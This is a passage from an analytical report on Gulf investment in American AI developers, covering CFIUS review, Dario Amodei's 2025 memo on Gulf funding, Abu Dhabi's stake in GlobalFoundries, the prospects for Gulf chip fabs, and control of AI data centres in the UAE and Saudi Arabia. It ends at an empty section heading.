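A stock market listing narrows shareholders' information advantage. American securities rules bar a listed company from giving important information to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential. Anthropic's Gulf investors can therefore probably learn less as shareholders now than they could before November 2026, while OpenAI's can still learn whatever their contracts allow.

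### What CFIUS can and cannot review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. It can impose conditions, and the president can block a deal or order the investor to sell. Until 2018 these powers covered only deals that gave a foreigner control of an American business. Congress then extended them to some minority stakes in companies that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, which very likely include the frontier developers.

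In such a company, a minority stake comes under review if the investor gets access to important non-public technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a role, beyond voting its shares, in substantive decisions about the technology or data. These rights matter more than the size of the stake, so a 1 per cent stake with an observer's place can come under review, while a purely passive stake of 10 per cent or less generally does not. The rules exclude financial information from the definition of technical information, so a fund can read a developer's financial forecasts and still count as passive.

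CFIUS has acted against a small Gulf investment in AI before. It reportedly made Prosperity7, an Aramco venture fund, sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip start-up that Altman had also backed. Prosperity7 had led a $25 million funding round for the company.

The American money in MGX's fund probably makes little difference to how CFIUS would treat it. The committee's rules focus on who makes a fund's investment decisions, and a foreign firm manages this fund and decides what it buys.

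However, CFIUS cannot review influence that involves no transaction, such as when an investor says it won't join the next funding round or a chief executive decides to leave a sentence critical of Abu Dhabi out of a speech. Ordinary loans are also generally outside its jurisdiction, unless they give the lender rights like those of an owner. That gap could become important if Gulf funds move from buying shares to lending. The Business Times points out that a lender can negotiate reporting duties and vetoes without owning shares. A Gulf fund that lent Anthropic $5 billion might therefore get more say over the company's conduct than MGX gets from a stake worth several times as much.

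The law also keeps companies' filings to CFIUS confidential. No decision about MGX's stakes is public, which could mean that the committee approved them, attached conditions or never had grounds to review them.

### Dario Amodei's 2025 memo

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also told his staff he would accept passive investment of the kind that CFIUS lets through. He made the case in an internal Slack message that WIRED obtained and reported in July 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he wrote that Anthropic would seek money from the UAE and Qatar even though this would "enrich dictators". He called this "a real downside".

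The argument began with Amodei's estimate that the region had $100 billion or more in capital. Gulf funds invest on that scale in a year, across all sectors. But MGX has probably invested only about $7 billion in Anthropic, so much less seems to have been available to one company on purely financial terms.

Amodei's next premise was that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without this capital. This was reasonable when he wrote it. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and had revenue of $4.6 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures that thezvi quotes, so $7 billion would have paid for nearly a year of computing. The premise looks weaker in hindsight, because by the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Without MGX's money it would still have had well over $120 billion.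 But Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, and a company that looked short of money might have had more trouble attracting the later investors.

Amodei's last premise was that a purely financial investment would give the Gulf states little hold over Anthropic. By contrast, he thought building large AI data centres in the region would be far more dangerous. Anthropic's share structure supports him on voting power. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, reports that the prospectus warns of institutional investors' limited influence.

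The second premise undermines the third. If Anthropic could not stay at the frontier without Gulf capital, the threat of losing that capital would give an investor influence even without a vote. If Anthropic needed the money less, taking it would be safer, but there would also be less reason to take it.

Amodei acknowledged part of this problem in the memo. He warned that the implicit promise of investment in later rounds could give Gulf investors soft power and make their requests harder to resist. He also worried that the very largest investments might require concessions. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without concessions, and to refuse any that investors requested. This policy is sensible, but only Anthropic and its investors know whether any investor requested concessions.

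He also answered the charge of hypocrisy, arguing that it is consistent for a company to say nobody should do something, fail to get that rule adopted, and then reluctantly do it once everyone else does. This defence is fairly strong against the security objection, because Gulf states would own parts of frontier developers whether or not Anthropic joined in. It is weaker against the moral objection, because Anthropic could have avoided enriching rulers it considered dictators whatever OpenAI and xAI did.

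The memo was a smaller change in Anthropic's position on Gulf money than it first appears. In March 2024, when FTX's stake in Anthropic was for sale, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national-security grounds but did not plan to object to Mubadala. The shares that Abu Dhabi's ATIC then bought carried no voting rights, according to CNBC. In 2025, Anthropic took the new step of seeking Gulf money for itself. Amodei named the UAE and Qatar as sources, but not Saudi Arabia, and no Saudi state fund is among Anthropic's known backers.

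The threat to withhold money has since lost most of its force at Anthropic, whose November share sales eventually raised about $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Shares were also scarce, and bankers told prospective buyers that existing backers would get priority, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. An investor on bad terms with Anthropic therefore had reason to worry about its own allocation. Anthropic may eventually have to raise more money from investors, since about $70 billion of its commitments fall due within a year. OpenAI is more exposed to the threat because it still depends on private rounds.

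### Have developers changed their positions?

If Gulf money makes developers cautious, the effect should be most visible in what they do and say about Gulf data centres, export controls and human rights.

Altman favoured working with Abu Dhabi well before it became a shareholder in OpenAI. OpenAI announced a partnership with G42 in October 2023, before MGX existed, and in February 2024 Altman was publicly suggesting the UAE as a place to test AI rules. MGX bought shares in October 2024, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi with G42 and others. The investment may have made the data-centre deal larger or quicker, but it did not create Altman's interest in one.

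xAI's project also came before the known investment. xAI and HUMAIN announced plans for a 500 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia in November 2025, and HUMAIN bought xAI shares early in 2026. The companies may have negotiated the two deals together. If so, the dates do not show whether HUMAIN invested partly to secure the data centre or xAI agreed to the data centre partly to secure the investment.

Microsoft does not need Gulf investors, but it has announced $15.2 billion of investment in the UAE, according to The National, and it owns part of G42. An American company can evidently favour Gulf data centres for ordinary commercial reasons, which weakens the inference that OpenAI and xAI did so to please their Gulf shareholders.

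Anthropic is a better test of shareholder influence because its earlier views were less convenient for Gulf governments. In 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI is introduced. In April 2025 Anthropic supported a US rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and asked the government to tighten parts of it.

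The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) invested in Anthropic in September 2025, attracted by its business customers and its models' skill at writing code, according to a source in Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025). In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. That shows he had not softened on export controls in general, but it is weak evidence against Gulf influence, because Gulf governments mainly want looser rules for themselves.

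*The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published the same month, is more relevant. It warned that undemocratic governments with large data centres on their territory might seize them and use the AI systems running there. A cautious chief executive could easily have left this out, weeks before MGX co-led a funding round. But he ranked the danger below the one from China and did not name any Gulf state in the passage. He may have wanted to avoid offending his investors, or he may have thought China the greater threat, as he had argued for years.

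Anthropic's position on the export rule is even harder to interpret, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, before Qatar invested, that it would rescind the rule. If Anthropic has since argued less for limits on chip exports to the Gulf, the investment could be the reason, but Anthropic could also be arguing less because the policy it was defending no longer exists.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is stronger evidence of independence. In March 2026, a few weeks after MGX co-led Anthropic's round, the US Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to the Business Times, the founders' control allowed Amodei to refuse the Pentagon's demands. Abu Dhabi depends on good relations with Washington and might well have preferred a settlement. Anthropic fought the designation in court, so either MGX applied no pressure or the pressure failed. In either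 case, MGX invested again in May. Still, Anthropic might give way on something it cares about less than how the military uses its models, such as whether to criticise Abu Dhabi.

Developers' statements on human rights are the least useful test of whether a shareholding gives influence. American AI developers said little about the treatment of dissidents or migrant workers in the Gulf before they took Gulf money, so their silence now is not a change. Amodei's remark about dictators came from a private message to staff, and he may have left similar language out of his public statements only because he was addressing a wider audience.

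Thezvi argues that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. If that is right, Anthropic adjusted its tone for prospective investors in general. MGX was one of them, but so were thousands of American institutions and savers, and the prospect of their money would have been enough reason to adjust it even without MGX.

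## Can Gulf money buy a place in chip manufacturing?

Abu Dhabi holds only small stakes in AI developers, but it owns most of GlobalFoundries, a company based in New York state that makes chips for other firms. GlobalFoundries does not make the processors used to train frontier models. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of those, and its closest competitors are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States.

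Because so few companies make AI chips, governments could reach every buyer by regulating the manufacturers. For example, to learn who holds large numbers of chips, governments could require manufacturers to put an identifying number in each chip and report every shipment to an inspector. Buyers would then receive registered chips even if their own governments had not agreed to the scheme. Tracking resales through dozens of countries would be slower, and sellers could easily hide some of them.

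Inspectors would have few buildings to visit, because one chip factory, or fab, can supply many AI processors. Fabs make chips on silicon discs called wafers, and a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 chips of the largest size. Nvidia's recent processors combine two such chips, so the 600,000 processors that HUMAIN plans to acquire would take about 20,000 wafers, ignoring defects. A fab that processes 40,000 wafers a month gets through that many in two weeks.

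Such a rule would not cover chips already sold, or Chinese fabs unless China took part. The government with authority over each fab would also have to enforce it. A Gulf state that controlled a leading fab could refuse, which would give it a much stronger position than a 1.5 per cent stake in Anthropic does.

### GlobalFoundries

In 2009 the American chip company AMD moved its factories into a new company, GlobalFoundries, with money from the Abu Dhabi state investor ATIC. AMD gave up its last shares in March 2012, leaving Abu Dhabi as the sole owner, according to an entry in the Bundestag lobby register (2025). Abu Dhabi also planned a chip factory at home in those years but never built it.

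Chip makers name each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. GlobalFoundries licensed its 14-nanometre process from Samsung, then tried to develop its own 7-nanometre process, the next major generation. It gave up in 2018 because it expected too few customers to cover the cost, and AMD took its 7-nanometre orders to TSMC. This is the best evidence about what Gulf money can do in chip manufacturing, since GlobalFoundries already had fabs, engineers and a very rich owner. But the decision was commercial, and a government that wanted advanced chips for strategic reasons might have kept paying.

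Mubadala, which took over ATIC's holding, has far more control over GlobalFoundries than any Gulf fund has over an AI developer. It held 81 per cent of the shares at the end of 2025, according to GlobalFoundries' *Form 20-F*. It can nominate a majority of the board, although it had designated only five of the thirteen directors. GlobalFoundries also needs Mubadala's consent to replace its chief executive, make an acquisition worth more than $300 million or materially change its business. Tim Breen, the current chief executive, worked at GlobalFoundries on secondment from Mubadala until the end of 2024.

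But Mubadala has been selling its GlobalFoundries shares. It offered 20 million in March 2026 (GlobalFoundries, 2026) and sold another 22 million in May. EnterpriseAM's *Mubadala capitalizes on US stock rally with USD 1.9 bn GlobalFoundries sale* reports that the May sale cut Mubadala's stake from 77 to 73 per cent. Mubadala keeps its vetoes until its stake falls below 30 per cent, so it could sell more than half of its remaining shares without losing them.

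The US government, meanwhile, is becoming a shareholder in GlobalFoundries, and an agreement in October will raise its stake to about 7 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *Japan to invest up to $21 billion in two US chip factories* (2026). In 2025 the company announced $16 billion of investment in New York and Vermont, as The National's *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries plans $16bn investment to expand US semiconductor manufacturing* (2025) reports. It will also build and operate two more New York fabs that Japan is paying for.

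Japan's terms give some idea of what a foreign government can get for its money. Japan will supply all the capital, up to $21 billion, in return for lower American tariffs. The US government will share ownership of the fabs and take half of the free cash flow until an agreed point, then 90 per cent. Breen wants to give American and Japanese customers priority, so Japan also gains some access to the chips. The company Abu Dhabi controls will earn fees, but others will own the fabs.

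GlobalFoundries does have a part in the AI supply chain. In October it agreed a $2 billion deal to supply TSMC with interposers, pieces of silicon that connect the chips inside a processor, according to The National's *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries and TSMC announce $2bn manufacturing agreement* (2026). Large-scale production should start in early 2028. However, manufacturers can make interposers with old processes. A fab that opened in Singapore in September will serve that market with processes of 40 to 130 nanometres, according to The Business Times' *VSMC opens US$7.8 billion chip fab in Singapore*. If GlobalFoundries withheld interposers, TSMC could probably replace them, though perhaps not quickly.

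### Altman's plan and the talks about UAE fabs

Sam Altman's early 2024 attempt to finance new fabs would have needed Gulf money on a much larger scale. He reportedly sought $5 trillion to $7 trillion and courted PIF, Mubadala and two other Abu Dhabi funds, according to Global Finance's *Altman Ups AI Arms Race*. The Decoder reports that Sheikh Tahnoon, SoftBank chief executive Masayoshi Son and TSMC also took part in the discussions.

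Hutcheson calculated in *Sam Altman's $7T play to save the semiconductor industry* that the higher figure, $7 trillion, was about 300 times the cost of a single very large fab. That works out at roughly $23 billion per fab. Mubadala, PIF and QIA together have assets of about $1.9 trillion, so selling everything they owned would have paid for little more than a quarter of the plan.

Altman also needed American support, and he reportedly met the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. GZERO Media published a prediction at the time that Washington would hesitate to involve the UAE government in chip manufacturing, even though Washington wanted more fabs in the United States. No network of fabs was built. OpenAI later worked with the American company Broadcom to design its own processor, but did not gain a factory.

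Later in 2024, TSMC and Samsung reportedly discussed building fabs in the UAE. According to The Decoder, the UAE would have paid for them, with Mubadala in a central role, and the United States would have had some oversight. Mubadala said it had no concrete plans to announce.

The TSMC talks resumed in 2025. TechSpot's *TSMC is once again in talks with US officials* reports that the company met Steve Witkoff, an envoy of President Trump, several times about a "gigafab", a complex of several plants. MGX was also involved. All About Industries' *TSMC has Plans for a Gigafab in the United Arab Emirates* relays speculation that six plants would cost $150 billion to $200 billion, or $25 billion to $33 billion each, which is close to Hutcheson's figure. But on 3 June 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company had no plans for a fab in the region because it had no customer there (Wu,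 2025).

The Gulf still seems to have little part in chip manufacturing. Chip projects in the region were worth $833 million in October 2026, about 0.05 per cent of the $1.68 trillion worldwide, according to MEED's *Gulf chip ambitions focus on design over fabs* (2026). A gigafab at the lower estimate would cost 180 times as much as all the region's projects combined.

Gulf governments now give priority to designing and assembling chips. In 2026 a UAE defence agency and the American arms company Lockheed Martin agreed to set up a chiplet facility, according to Dayanand's *UAE to build chiplet facility for defence, AI and aerospace systems*. Chiplets are small chips that engineers combine in one package. The first named use is weapon guidance systems. The agreement covers design and assembly, so another company would still have to manufacture the chiplets.

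G42 partners with Cerebras, an American designer of AI processors, and HUMAIN deals with chip designers mainly as a buyer of finished processors. Neither relationship gives the Gulf company control of a factory. MGX, PIF and HUMAIN have no known controlling stake in a company that makes advanced chips.

### Which obstacles can money remove?

A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's pattern onto a wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. A Gulf fund could afford dozens, even at a few hundred million dollars each, but ASML needs an export licence from the Dutch government, which the US has pressed to be strict. The Dutch have never let ASML ship one to China, despite China's enormous spending on its chip industry. The UAE has much better relations with both the Dutch and US governments, and its membership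 of Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip supply chains, may help it get approval. Both governments would still be more likely to approve machines for a fab run by TSMC than for one under Emirati control.

Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps, and a manufacturer has to adjust them until most of the chips on a wafer work. A Gulf state can buy the knowledge of how to do this only from a company willing to sell it. A licence may not be enough to keep a fab at the leading edge, since GlobalFoundries licensed one generation of process technology from Samsung and then failed to produce the next.

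TechSpot notes that the UAE lacks skilled chip workers. GlobalFoundries employs about 14,000 people, roughly 70 per cent of them engineers or technicians. High salaries could attract many such people, and the UAE already relies on foreign workers in most industries. If TSMC ran a fab there, it could also transfer its own staff. But an independent fab would have to recruit from the few companies that know how to make these chips, and those companies would try hard to keep their best people.

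A fab needs suppliers of very pure gases and chemicals, and technicians who can repair its equipment at short notice. Singapore has spent decades building its chip industry. A Gulf government could pay suppliers to open local branches, but a single fab might not give them enough business to stay without subsidies. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 would also worry any company that needed weekly imports of materials.

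**Water** scarcity is the easiest obstacle to overcome with money, even in a desert. If a large fab used 40,000 cubic metres a day and desalinated water cost $1 per cubic metre, the annual bill would be about $15 million. Even with the added cost of further purification, the total would be tiny compared with the cost of the fab.

A new fab takes years to reach full production. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. The Singapore fab uses much simpler processes, yet it won't reach full capacity until 2029, about three years after opening. Quick permits and round-the-clock construction would save some time, but engineers would still have to install the machines and get the process working.

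A Gulf government could subsidise a fab's prices to attract customers, or promise to buy part of its output. A purchase promise would only partly answer Wei's objection, because HUMAIN and G42 buy finished processors from companies such as Nvidia, and Nvidia chooses which fab makes its chips. The two Gulf companies could ask Nvidia to have some chips made locally, but they would have little leverage while other customers were waiting for the same chips.

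### What would each position give a Gulf government?

| Position | What the government could grant | What it could refuse | Who could frustrate a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning shares in a foreign chip maker | Capital; consent to mergers and large deals | The same | The government of the country where the fabs are |
| Hosting a foreign company's fab | Land, power and permits; entry for inspectors | The same, up to closing the fab | The operator and its home government |
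| Controlling an independent leading-edge fab | Chips for chosen buyers; compliance with rules on chip making | The same | Governments that license machines and parts |

Abu Dhabi has some bargaining power through Mubadala's stake in GlobalFoundries. Mubadala could refuse to let the company merge with a competitor, so Washington would have to bargain with the fund if it wanted the merger. Mubadala could not realistically make a New York fab cut off American customers, because the US government has legal authority over the site and would almost certainly intervene. The stake also would not help Abu Dhabi much in talks about frontier AI, since GlobalFoundries makes none of the main processors used for it.

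A government that hosts a chip factory has more to offer in talks on AI governance. If a treaty required inspectors to count AI chips at the factory, they would need the government's permission to enter, and it could ask for a say in the rules in return. Its leverage would depend on the factory's share of world output. Taiwan wants TSMC to keep its newest processes at home, so a factory in the UAE would probably make somewhat older chips. The American oversight proposed in 2024 would also have required Abu Dhabi, before construction began, to give up some of its freedom to refuse entry.

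A government hosting a fab could threaten to close or seize it, but it could carry out such a drastic threat only once. The operator would withdraw its engineers and suppliers would stop sending parts and chemicals, so the host probably could not keep the fab running. Global chip supply would fall somewhat for a time, and the host would lose the fab and any chance of attracting another.

An independent leading-edge fab would give a Gulf government the most bargaining power. The government could sell chips to a developer that other countries had agreed not to supply, or refuse to put identifying numbers in them. Other governments would then have a strong reason to bring it into their agreement, but also a reason to stop the fab from being built. The Dutch government could stop it by refusing to license exports of the lithography machines it needs. Even after the fab opened, the Dutch could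 withhold spare parts and the next generation of equipment. The Gulf state would be fully independent only if it could also make the machines, which not even Taiwan can do.

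## Who controls the AI data centres built in the Gulf?

The Gulf states have no leading-edge chip fabs, but they can house chips made elsewhere. The UAE and Saudi Arabia can pay for the land, power and buildings, while American companies design most of the chips and often run them. Control of a data centre in Abu Dhabi can therefore be divided between Emirati and American organisations.

Control of an AI data centre can be divided into five kinds. Whoever owns the land and the power supply decides whether the data centre runs. The owner of the chips decides who may use them. The operator, which runs the computing systems day to day, decides whose programs run and can often see what customers are doing. Control over model weights, the parameters produced by training, matters because anyone who copies these files can run the model on other machines. The applicable law determines which courts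 and officials can give orders to any of these parties.

Shutting down a data centre takes much less control than using it. The UAE could cut the electricity to a cluster that OpenAI runs, but that would not give it OpenAI's models. OpenAI could lock its accounts and withdraw its engineers, but G42 would still have the building and quite possibly the chips. Training a large model there would require power, working chips, suitable software and people who know how to run the system.

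### Four partnerships compared

*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared four partnerships between American companies and the Gulf. The table rearranges that comparison by the five kinds of control and updates it to late 2026. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, AWS is Amazon's, and Khazna is G42's data-centre subsidiary.

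| | Microsoft–G42 | Stargate UAE | AWS–HUMAIN | Nvidia–HUMAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | G42, through Khazna | G42, probably through Khazna | Owner of the building undisclosed | HUMAIN or a partner |
| Chips | Microsoft | Nvidia supplies them; owner undisclosed | AWS, in its own servers | HUMAIN; some tenants bring their own |
| Daily operation | Microsoft runs Azure; G42 runs the building | OpenAI and Oracle, once it opens | AWS runs the cloud systems | HUMAIN, except where tenants run their own |
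| Model weights | Each model's developer, with Microsoft as host | OpenAI, for its own models | HUMAIN, for the Saudi models it trains | HUMAIN and its tenants, each for their own |
| Law | UAE law; US export licences; assurance agreement | UAE law; US export licences; agreement between the governments | Saudi law; US export rules | Saudi law; US export licences |
| Status | Operating | First part due by the end of 2026 | Planned | First part due by the end of 2026 |

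The entries on weights follow from who trains and hosts the models, because the contracts are not public.

Chavez thought HUMAIN had the most independence in its partnership with Nvidia, since Nvidia sells the chips and HUMAIN runs them. This is still broadly true, but HUMAIN has since promised much of its capacity to foreign companies. In October 2026 it expanded its Nvidia agreement to as much as 84 MW, of which 50 MW is for an unnamed American client, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). HUMAIN's partner DataVolt will own and operate the site at Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea. The Dutch cloud company Nebius plans to take up to 50 MW there and install its own Nvidia-powered systems, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. HUMAIN may therefore act more as a property developer than an operator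 at Oxagon.

The division of work at Stargate UAE is clearer now than when Chavez wrote. G42 is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, according to Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026). AWS and HUMAIN said in November 2025 that their "AI Zone" could hold up to 150,000 AI chips, but they have not disclosed who will own the building. The zone is separate from the ordinary cloud region that AWS intends to open in Saudi Arabia in December, according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026).

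Gulf governments' position is strongest in law. Chavez notes that the UAE keeps primary jurisdiction over data centres on its soil unless it agrees otherwise with Washington, so American oversight depends on contracts and export licences. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said in November that data centres must be "secured as sovereign assets from the first design drawing". According to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026), he wanted protection to cover every vendor with remote access, presumably including American operators.

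But American law also applies to some of these data centres. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can obtain a legal order for data that an American company controls, even if the servers are in Riyadh. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that this includes records of what people ask an AI model. A ministry's questions could reveal which crises it is preparing for, and a national oil company's could reveal its production forecasts.

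Some data centres in the Gulf have no American operator. The Chinese company Alibaba opened its second one in Dubai in October 2025, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط*, an Arabic article on an industry report.

### The Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement

When Microsoft bought its stake in G42 in April 2024, the two companies also signed the most detailed known agreement on dividing control of Gulf data centres. They named it the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, although they are its only parties. The US and UAE governments had a say in the negotiations. The companies have not released the text, so what is known of its terms comes from their statements and from press reports, which Chavez collects.

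G42 has to check who its customers are and turn away Chinese entities. Banks make similar checks when they identify a new client and trace who owns it. A front company registered in Dubai with respectable owners could still pass the check, rent computing time and resell it to someone in Shanghai. G42 would probably notice only if it also monitored how customers used the chips.

Microsoft has also considered a "vault within a vault", its term for a secured area inside G42's building that would isolate the advanced chips and model weights. G42's technicians could maintain the cooling and power but could not enter the area or log in to the machines. The weights need this protection even more than the chips do because they are easier to steal. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on a one-terabyte drive, while stealing ten thousand chips would take lorries and a warehouse.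 It is not publicly known whether Microsoft built the vault.

A joint compliance committee is meant to meet every quarter to review risks and check that Microsoft and G42 are keeping to the terms. Quarterly meetings may be enough to catch lax customer checks, but someone could copy a model's weights in an afternoon. Both companies also have a financial stake in G42's growth, because Microsoft is a shareholder. But Microsoft has far more to lose in Washington than in Abu Dhabi, so it has good reason to report a serious breach.

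If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, though these would not recover any model weights that had been copied. The case would go to a private tribunal that the parties help choose, so Microsoft would not have to use UAE courts to sue a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. More than 170 countries, including the UAE, have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards, so Microsoft could also pursue G42's assets abroad. The US government is not a party to the agreement and apparently could not bring a claim itself, so it would have to withdraw export licences instead.

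The agreement seems to cover only the Azure systems that Microsoft runs in G42's buildings. Stargate UAE had no equivalent agreement when Chavez wrote, and G42's other projects with non-Microsoft technology also appear to fall outside this one. G42 also voluntarily removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. It could reverse those steps without breaching the agreement, but doing so would probably endanger its supply of American chips.

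### How many chips fit in a gigawatt?

Converting megawatts into chips gives a better idea of a data centre's computing power. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 system holds 72 chips and draws about 140 kilowatts, according to an analyst estimate that Chavez cites. That is 1.94 kilowatts per chip, or about 2 kilowatts with a small allowance for overheads. At that rate, 200 MW would power about 100,000 chips, 1 GW about 500,000, and the full 5 GW campus planned in Abu Dhabi about 2.5 million. If the 200 MW also has to cover cooling, and cooling adds a quarter to what the racks draw, it would power around 80,000 chips.

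Chavez's main text gives 100,000 chips for the whole 1 GW Stargate cluster, but one of his endnotes gives the same number for 200 MW. The endnote is almost certainly right. Nvidia and HUMAIN announced in October that 14 MW would power about 6,000 chips, or 2.3 kilowatts each, and that 70 MW would power about 21,000 next-generation Vera Rubin chips, or 3.3 kilowatts each. With only 100,000 chips on a gigawatt, each would have 10 kilowatts, three times what even the newer chips need.

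The price of Stargate UAE supports the same conclusion. Reuters puts the 1 GW cluster at $30 billion in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). At Chavez's estimates of $51,000 to $56,000 per chip and $8.8 billion for the building, a cluster would cost about $14 billion with 100,000 chips and $34 billion to $37 billion with 500,000. The reported price is closer to the cost with 500,000 chips. Hancock gave the same $30 billion as the cost of the whole 5 GW campus, but that would be far too little for a campus of that size. These checks are indirect because the HUMAIN figures describe a different project, but they make the 1 GW reading unlikely.

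A campus that takes years to build will use several generations of chips. If G42 filled all 5 GW with Vera Rubin systems at 3.3 kilowatts per chip, it could run 1.5 million chips instead of 2.5 million, although each would do more computation.

### What is operating now?

Peng Xiao of G42 told the Dubai AI Festival that American partners were coming to the UAE for computing capacity "because we are able to deliver now", The National reported. The largest projects will take longer than this suggests.

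| Project | Announced | Furthest stage reached | Operating in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI campus, including Stargate UAE | 5 GW | First 200 MW due by the end of 2026 | None announced |
| HUMAIN and DataVolt, Oxagon | 1.5 GW | 100 MW under construction | None; first capacity due late 2027 |
| HUMAIN, Riyadh (Al-Saad) | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | At tender | None |
| HUMAIN with Nvidia | 84 MW | Installation of 14 MW due to start in late 2026 | None announced |
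| HUMAIN with AMD | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Up to 250 MW more planned from 2027 | Some; amount undisclosed |

The last two rows describe chip supplies, which may go into buildings that HUMAIN has announced elsewhere, so adding the figures together could double-count.

The US and UAE presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. In late October 2026, the first 200 MW was still expected by the end of the year, but the campus's partners had not announced a start by mid-November. The plan is then to add 250 MW every quarter, according to Al Bayan. Even if G42 kept to that pace, the campus would not reach 5 GW until late 2031. It could then use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's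 AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

Arab News reported in September that HUMAIN's systems with AMD chips had begun serving customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad. HUMAIN's buildings are mostly at an earlier stage. Work on the first 100 MW at Oxagon began around the start of September, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October HUMAIN was still seeking a contractor for the Riyadh site, a job estimated at $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

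HUMAIN has set a target of 1.7 GW of data centre capacity for 2027 and wants more than 6 GW by 2034, twice its goal for 2030. The 2027 target looks out of reach. Saudi Arabia had 290.5 MW of data centres of every kind in September, and Al Bayan lists another 486 MW under construction. Even if builders finished all of it next year and HUMAIN owned every data centre in the country, it would have less than half of its 2027 target. HUMAIN may be counting capacity that it has contracted for but not built.

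Al Bayan puts operating data centre capacity across the six Gulf states at 1,056 MW, including 476 MW in the UAE. Much of this capacity serves ordinary websites and businesses. The planned Abu Dhabi campus would have almost five times the region's current total.

### Can Gulf laboratories train frontier models?

Gulf laboratories have trained capable models but none at the frontier. The largest attempt was Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released in September 2023. TII trained the model's 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations at six operations per parameter per token. One outside estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 130 times as many.

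TII then turned to smaller models. Its Falcon 3 models of December 2024 had at most 10 billion parameters, and its Falcon-H1 models of May 2025 had at most 34 billion. Smaller models are much cheaper to run because producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. A 34-billion-parameter model therefore needs less than a fifth of the computation of Falcon 180B per token. Smaller models also suit companies and ministries that want to run a model on their own machines.

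A smaller model can take as much computation to train as a larger one. TII trained the Falcon-H1 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. If the largest one used all of them, its training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, almost the same as Falcon 180B. TII seems to have kept its training runs about the same size while American developers made theirs many times larger.

Other Gulf laboratories have saved on training by building on other developers' models. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi worked with G42 and Cerebras to build K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's freely available Qwen. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* found no evident contractual barrier to using Qwen, even though G42 had accepted American conditions on its Chinese ties. Washington's control over chips therefore doesn't determine which models run on them. The university has since released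 a second version built on its own base model. Qatar's Fanar project focuses on Arabic, where a developer can do useful work without matching the largest American models.

More chips would remove one obstacle. If each GB300 performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the 100,000 chips in Stargate's first 200 MW could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months. HUMAIN's first 6,000 chips from the new Nvidia agreement would need more than two and a half years for the same run, though they could repeat Falcon 180B's training in about a week. But OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the Stargate cluster, so TII would need their agreement to train on it, or a separate allocation of chips.

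The shortage of people may last longer. Spring Fu, who runs a training academy at the Abu Dhabi university, told Khaleej Times that "compute can be bought or built" but sits idle without people who can use it. Stanford University found that the concentration of AI talent in the UAE grew by 121 per cent between 2019 and 2025, faster than in any other country it measured. That growth covers many kinds of AI worker, and few people anywhere have experience with the largest training runs. A Gulf laboratory could probably train a model close to the frontier within a few years if its government reserved a large cluster for it and hired some of those people, but no current partnership meets either condition.

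### How small expansions escape review

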